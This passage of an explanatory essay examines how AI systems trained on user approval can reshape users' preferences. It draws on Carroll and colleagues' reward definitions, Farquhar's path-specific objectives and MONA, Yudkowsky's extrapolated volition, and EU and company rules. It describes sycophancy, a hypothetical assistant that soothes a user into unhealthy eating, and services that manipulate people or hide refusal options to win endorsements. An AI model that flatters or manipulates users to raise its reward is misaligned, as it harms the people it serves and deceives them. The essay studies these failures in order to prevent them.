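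But artificial users change however their programmers assumed they would, so a simulation can show what a system would do if people's tastes responded that way, but not whether they really respond that way.

The evidence from working systems is harder to interpret. Stuart Russell claims that social media systems contributed to the resurgence of fascism, though he adds that some people helped. That is a large claim to rest on an argument about incentives. According to Quanta Magazine, users and computer scientists noticed that YouTube, which aimed to maximise viewing time, seemed to recommend more and more extreme videos. After one researcher watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube recommended white supremacist videos to her. She also found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

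Her reports are evidence of what YouTube recommended, but not of how the videos affected viewers. A man who ends up watching ultramarathons may have been changed by the videos, or he may have wanted to run long distances all along and only now found the right videos. Stuart Russell calls the first case *preference change* and the second *preference update*, in which someone learns more about what she already prefers. The viewing figures would look the same in both cases.

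A similar question arises with language models, because companies train them partly on people's reactions. Usually, people compare several answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. Carroll and colleagues point out that people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can therefore get its answers chosen by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. This might explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers had documented by 2023.

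Carroll and colleagues imagine how this could go further. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it keeps encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied with the assistant and would rate it highly if the company asked.

Ratings given afterwards can be misleading even when nobody's preferences have changed. In an experiment that Stuart Russell describes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people put a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds with the water one degree warmer. Most preferred to repeat the longer version, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember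 the worst moment and the end, and mostly ignore how long an experience lasted. A machine trained on such ratings would learn to add the 30 seconds.

Sycophancy is evidence that training on people's approval can reward something other than serving them well. It isn't evidence that the people have changed, because a flatterer may be satisfying an existing desire for praise.

The best evidence that machines can influence people comes from the persuasion experiments described earlier, but the researchers had told those systems to persuade. The experiments therefore help show what a machine could do, but not what it would learn to do if a company trained it only to keep people satisfied.

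Most of the effect had also worn off by the time the researchers followed up, whereas Priya's example assumed that her preferences changed for good. But a news service sends its readers stories regularly, not just once. If Priya's taste for outrage would fade after a month without it, the service can maintain that taste by sending her more, and it has a reason to do so as long as outrage scores 9.

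To find out whether this happens, researchers could randomly assign readers to two versions of the same news service, one trained to get as many clicks as possible today and the other to get as many as possible over a year. After the year, both groups would choose from the same selection of stories. If the second group chose more outrage, the version trained for the year's clicks would probably have changed what they wanted to read, or at least what they believed about the world. The researchers would then have to follow readers after they left the service to see how long the change lasted.

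A company that runs such a service could do this more easily than anyone else. But if the second version had changed its readers, it would probably also have earned more clicks, which the company would have to give up to act on the finding.

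## What rules could stop a machine from reshaping its users' desires?

If a company doesn't want its news service to give Priya a taste for outrage, it can change how it scores the service or restrict what the service may do. A ban on all influence would be too strict, because some people want help to change. Alice, for example, has asked her AI assistant to help her eat well. A good rule would protect Priya and still let the assistant help Alice.

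Such a rule is surprisingly hard to write, because the two cases can look the same to a machine. Suppose a fast-food dinner is worth 5 to Alice and a healthy one 2, but five healthy dinners in a row would permanently change her tastes, making healthy dinners worth 9 to her and fast food 1. These are Priya's figures, with fast food in place of balanced news and healthy dinners in place of outrage. A rule based only on the figures must treat both women alike.

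### Eight ways to score a machine

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means for a machine to serve someone whose preferences can change. The table applies them to Priya and Alice over 30 days, on the assumption that without the machine Priya would keep reading balanced news, Alice would keep eating fast food, and neither would change.

| Definition | How it scores the machine | Result for Priya and Alice |
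| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | By what she wants each day | Changes both |
| Final reward | By what she wants at the end | Changes both |
| Initial reward | By what she wants at the start | Changes neither |
| Natural shifts reward | By what she would have wanted each day without the machine | Changes neither |
| Constrained real-time reward | By what she wants each day, but the machine must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Changes neither |
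| Myopic reward | By what she wants today, ignoring later days | Changes neither |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | No single score; every set of preferences she could have must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Changes neither |

Final reward permits even more influence than real-time reward. Under real-time reward, the news service had a reason to change Priya only if it planned at least nine days ahead. Planning five days ahead is enough under final reward, because five days of outrage score 45 by the preferences she would end up with, while five days of balanced news score only 25 by the preferences she would have kept.

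Initial reward protects Priya only because she starts out liking balanced news. If she had already preferred outrage, the service would keep showing it to her even if she later began to tire of it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging them after he might have come to question them. Updating the chatbot's record of his preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

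Initial reward can even push people away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then be unhappy and want to stop. Because initial reward judges the assistant by Derek's original ambition, the assistant should keep him writing however miserable he is.

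The natural shifts reward lets people's preferences develop, but it gives the machine no credit for helping anyone develop better ones. It also protects Priya only if she would have kept her preferences anyway. If her friends would have given her a taste for outrage next month, the service is rewarded for sending her outrage from then on. The constrained real-time reward is stricter, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves the machine nothing to do.

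Privileged reward can give the right answer in both cases if we pick Priya's first preferences and Alice's later ones. But then we have decided for ourselves which preferences should count. We might manage that for a machine that only plans meals, but a general assistant could affect its user's politics, hobbies and friendships, and nobody could pick the correct preferences for all of these in advance.

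ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to avoid that choice. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the courses of action that pass this test, the rule discards any for which another is better by at least one set of preferences and worse by none. If doing nothing means leaving Priya with balanced news, each day of outrage is 3 units worse by her initial preferences, so the service may not send any. For the same reason, Alice's assistant may not serve her any healthy dinners.

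The result also depends on what we count as doing nothing. Suppose Priya would read no news without the service, and this is worth 0 to her by either set of preferences. Thirty days of outrage score 60 by her first preferences and 270 by her changed ones. Both scores are above 0, so the rule now permits the service to change her.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also give a pair of cases like ours. In one, an AI system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she is energetic. The figures are identical in both cases, yet many people would protect Bob from the influence and at least hesitate to protect Diana from it. So a satisfactory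 rule needs information that isn't in the figures. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

### Removing the incentive

Designers could instead leave the machine able to change people but make sure that it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to do this. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. A reader's preferences are an example. The method has three steps:

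1. The designers decide which parts of the world are delicate.
2. They estimate how those parts would develop if the machine followed some harmless default.
3. They score each action as if the delicate parts had developed in that way, whatever the machine actually does to them.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a machine whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path scores 1 and the short path scores 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary machine pushes the person into the river and scores 10. Under the new method, the designers score the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the machine takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the machine takes the short path.

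Priya's news service would work similarly. If the designers estimate that her preferences would stay as they are, 30 days of outrage score 60 instead of 235, so the service sends balanced news, which scores 150. The service could still change her preferences, but doing so would not raise its score.

The method protects Priya only if accidental changes are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. Political beliefs may be stable in this sense, since most people hear from many sides. But suppose that Priya most likes to read reports about corruption, and that these also enrage her most. The service would send them because she likes them, and she would change even though it wasn't trying to change her.

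Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which they programmed artificial users to become more interested in any topic they saw. The method lost little accuracy and slowed the drift in users' tastes, but didn't stop it. Even a system that picked topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate system caused more because it kept showing users the same topics.

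For Alice, much depends on the first step, deciding what is delicate. If the designers treat her tastes as delicate, the assistant has no reason to help her change them, and may as well order fast food. If they don't, it has a reason to help her, but it could also gain by making her tastes worse if worse tastes were easier to satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision. The second step is also difficult, because designers can't observe beliefs and preferences directly, and experiments alone can't give them the estimate for effects that build up over several steps.

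In 2025, Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed another method, MONA, which combines a short horizon with human foresight. The machine learns from the immediate result of each step and from an overseer's opinion of where the step is likely to lead, but not from what happens later. An editor could mark down a day of outrage, and the service would never learn that five such days bring a higher reward later. A dietitian could approve a healthy dinner that Alice rates at only 2. This would give the right result for both women, but only because the editor and the dietitian already know which changes are good. The researchers tested MONA on tasks such as programming, not on changes in what people want.

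### Changes the user endorses

We could let users decide, rather than an editor or a dietitian. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation, and think that drawing the line requires considering people's preferences about what they want and how they come to want it. A machine could follow this idea by making only the changes its user endorses. Priya would presumably refuse if the service offered to give her a taste for outrage, while Alice has asked for help. Their answers provide information that the figures lacked.

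The machine has to ask before the change, since the change itself might well lead Priya to approve of it afterwards. But asking beforehand doesn't settle which request to follow if the user later changes her mind. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant always follows her latest request, it can't help her keep her resolution, but if it always follows the first, she can no longer decide what it orders. She could agree in advance to something milder, such as a reminder and a half-hour wait before the assistant orders the burger. That seems reasonable for a meal, but less so if she has asked it to stop her from contacting a violent former partner.

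Endorsement also comes in degrees. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Alice loves burgers and faintly wishes she liked kale, the assistant needn't try to change her tastes. But someone has to judge how strong each preference is, and if the machine does so, it could favour whichever answer raises its score.

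The machine might also learn to obtain endorsements. If a service scores higher once Priya agrees to a change, it can raise its score by making agreement more attractive. It could offer her "stories that matter" without mentioning that they will make her angry, or hide the button for refusing behind four screens. Franklin and colleagues discuss the second kind of trick, which behavioural scientists call *sludge*. One remedy would be to combine the two approaches and treat Priya's endorsement as delicate, so that the service scores no higher for getting it. The service would then gain less from biasing the question, though a badly worded question could still mislead her.

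### What people would want if they knew more

People can also endorse changes by mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He was thinking of machines far more intelligent than people, not of news services.

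Yudkowsky's simplest example resembles the case of Ron, who wanted the wrong medicine. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a harder case, Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky thinks that, on these terms, Fred wouldn't want Steve to die.

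The further we move from the actual person, the less we can trust conclusions about what he would want. Yudkowsky describes three difficulties. *Spread* is unpredictability about what someone would want. *Muddle* is contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He thought a machine should need much more certainty and agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something. If our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is probably a reason not to let anyone destroy it all, but it isn't a good reason to make people eat it now.

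By this standard the service shouldn't change Priya, who would refuse if she understood what five days of outrage would do to her. If she had already changed because she feared a civil war that wasn't coming, learning the truth might change her back, but it might not if she had changed because she enjoyed being angry. Alice's wish to eat better is part of who she wishes she were, so it counts in favour of helping her. But on some evenings she is muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, because she will complain if she doesn't get the burger and regret it if she does.

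The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people, which depends on how strong and clear their wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where people's wishes would diverge, the machine should leave their options open. If it can't work out what they would want, it should ask its programmers or shut down safely instead of guessing.

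Bertrand Russell wanted education and institutions to produce compatible desires, whereas Yudkowsky's machine predicts which desires people would come to share and acts on those. Suppose the dissenter and his ninety-nine neighbours would still disagree about worship after learning everything relevant. Russell's argument gives the town a reason to change somebody's desires, but the machine has no shared wish to act on.

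The difference is less clear once we ask how the machine makes its prediction. To work out what people would want if they had grown up further together, it must model how they would influence each other and choose which influences to include. Yudkowsky suggested that trashy television might not be worth including. If the model included only influences that bring people together, the modeller would have produced much of the predicted harmony. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to settle how the machine extrapolates them, but he recognised that programmers must choose where it starts.

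It is also doubtful that people would agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that human values might not converge, and lists this among the proposal's main problems. Helen and Tom could know everything about London and sheep and still want to live in different places. Thinking faster won't end the conflict between two rivals who each want to be the richer. People might still agree on more general matters. Two candidates for President can both want an election to decide between them, although each wants to win. Yudkowsky himself thought such a machine should set a few simple background rules and not manage the details of people's lives.

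Yudkowsky called his essay obsolete almost as soon as he had written it, because he had confused a way of finding out what people want with a description of a good world to live in. But one of his warnings applies well to ordinary assistants. He wrote that a person shouldn't act on guesses about a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still says no, the person should accept that answer. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman machine would need different precautions, but an ordinary assistant such as a meal planner is much more like a friend.

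### Norms instead of preferences

All these proposals try to find the right preferences for the machine to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong aim for most AI systems. It proposes that each system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

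Tan and colleagues argue that a machine can't always choose between a person's earlier and later preferences by picking the better informed ones. In changes like Helen's, where people drift, decide to live differently, or adapt to oppressive circumstances, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They suggest that the machine should then consider what a good assistant would do. They would still let machines learn preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost.

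This approach can treat Priya and Alice differently because it considers what each machine is for. Readers might agree that a news service should inform them without enraging them to keep them reading. They might also agree that a diet assistant should encourage its users, remind them of their plans and accept a firm refusal. Neither standard depends on whether the change would raise anyone's score.

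Agreement also lets people object to effects their clicks don't record. For example, Priya and her neighbour could reject a service that satisfied them both as readers by making them furious at each other's parties.

But agreement depends on what people want when they negotiate. If the service had already given most of its readers a taste for outrage, they might approve of a standard that permitted it. A town that hated its dissenter might agree on standards that ignored him, or leave him out of the negotiation. Tan and colleagues could reply that a fair negotiation must include him and give him a real chance to object. That seems right, but then we need an account of fairness that doesn't depend on what the townspeople happen to want.

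A more practical objection is that people can't negotiate every case. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that machines should approximate the agreement people would reach, using quicker methods when time or computing power is short. Alice's assistant, for example, could apply a simple rule about refusals without simulating a debate among dieters and doctors. But the machine may only be guessing what people would accept. If it guesses wrongly, there is no agreement, so people need a way to find out what it assumed and to object.

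### Law and company rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. In the 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues discuss, Article 5 covered subliminal techniques meant to distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm. The version adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim or only the effect. But a technique is banned only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

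The ban doesn't stop an assistant from openly helping Alice, but it may not protect Priya much. A regulator would have to show that choosing stories she tends to click on is a manipulative technique and that it caused her significant harm, which would be difficult if every story was true. The article also covers decisions rather than desires, and once Priya has a taste for outrage, each click is a decision that matches what she now wants.

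AI companies have written broader rules for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also tells Claude to consider whether users would endorse their reliance on it on reflection, which resembles the rule about endorsed change. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

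These rules cover influence that Article 5 would probably miss, such as an assistant that quietly leaves out one side of an argument. But they apply to assistants that talk to people, and a system that only ranks news stories could change what Priya wants without saying anything to her. The company also judges how well its own models comply, and it can rewrite the rules when it likes.

A written rule may also conflict with how a company trains its model. Even if Alice's assistant is told not to manipulate her, training on users' ratings may teach it to soothe her worries in ways that no reader of a single conversation would call manipulation. To detect this, the company would have to follow many users like Alice for months and compare what they eat with what they had asked the assistant to help them eat.
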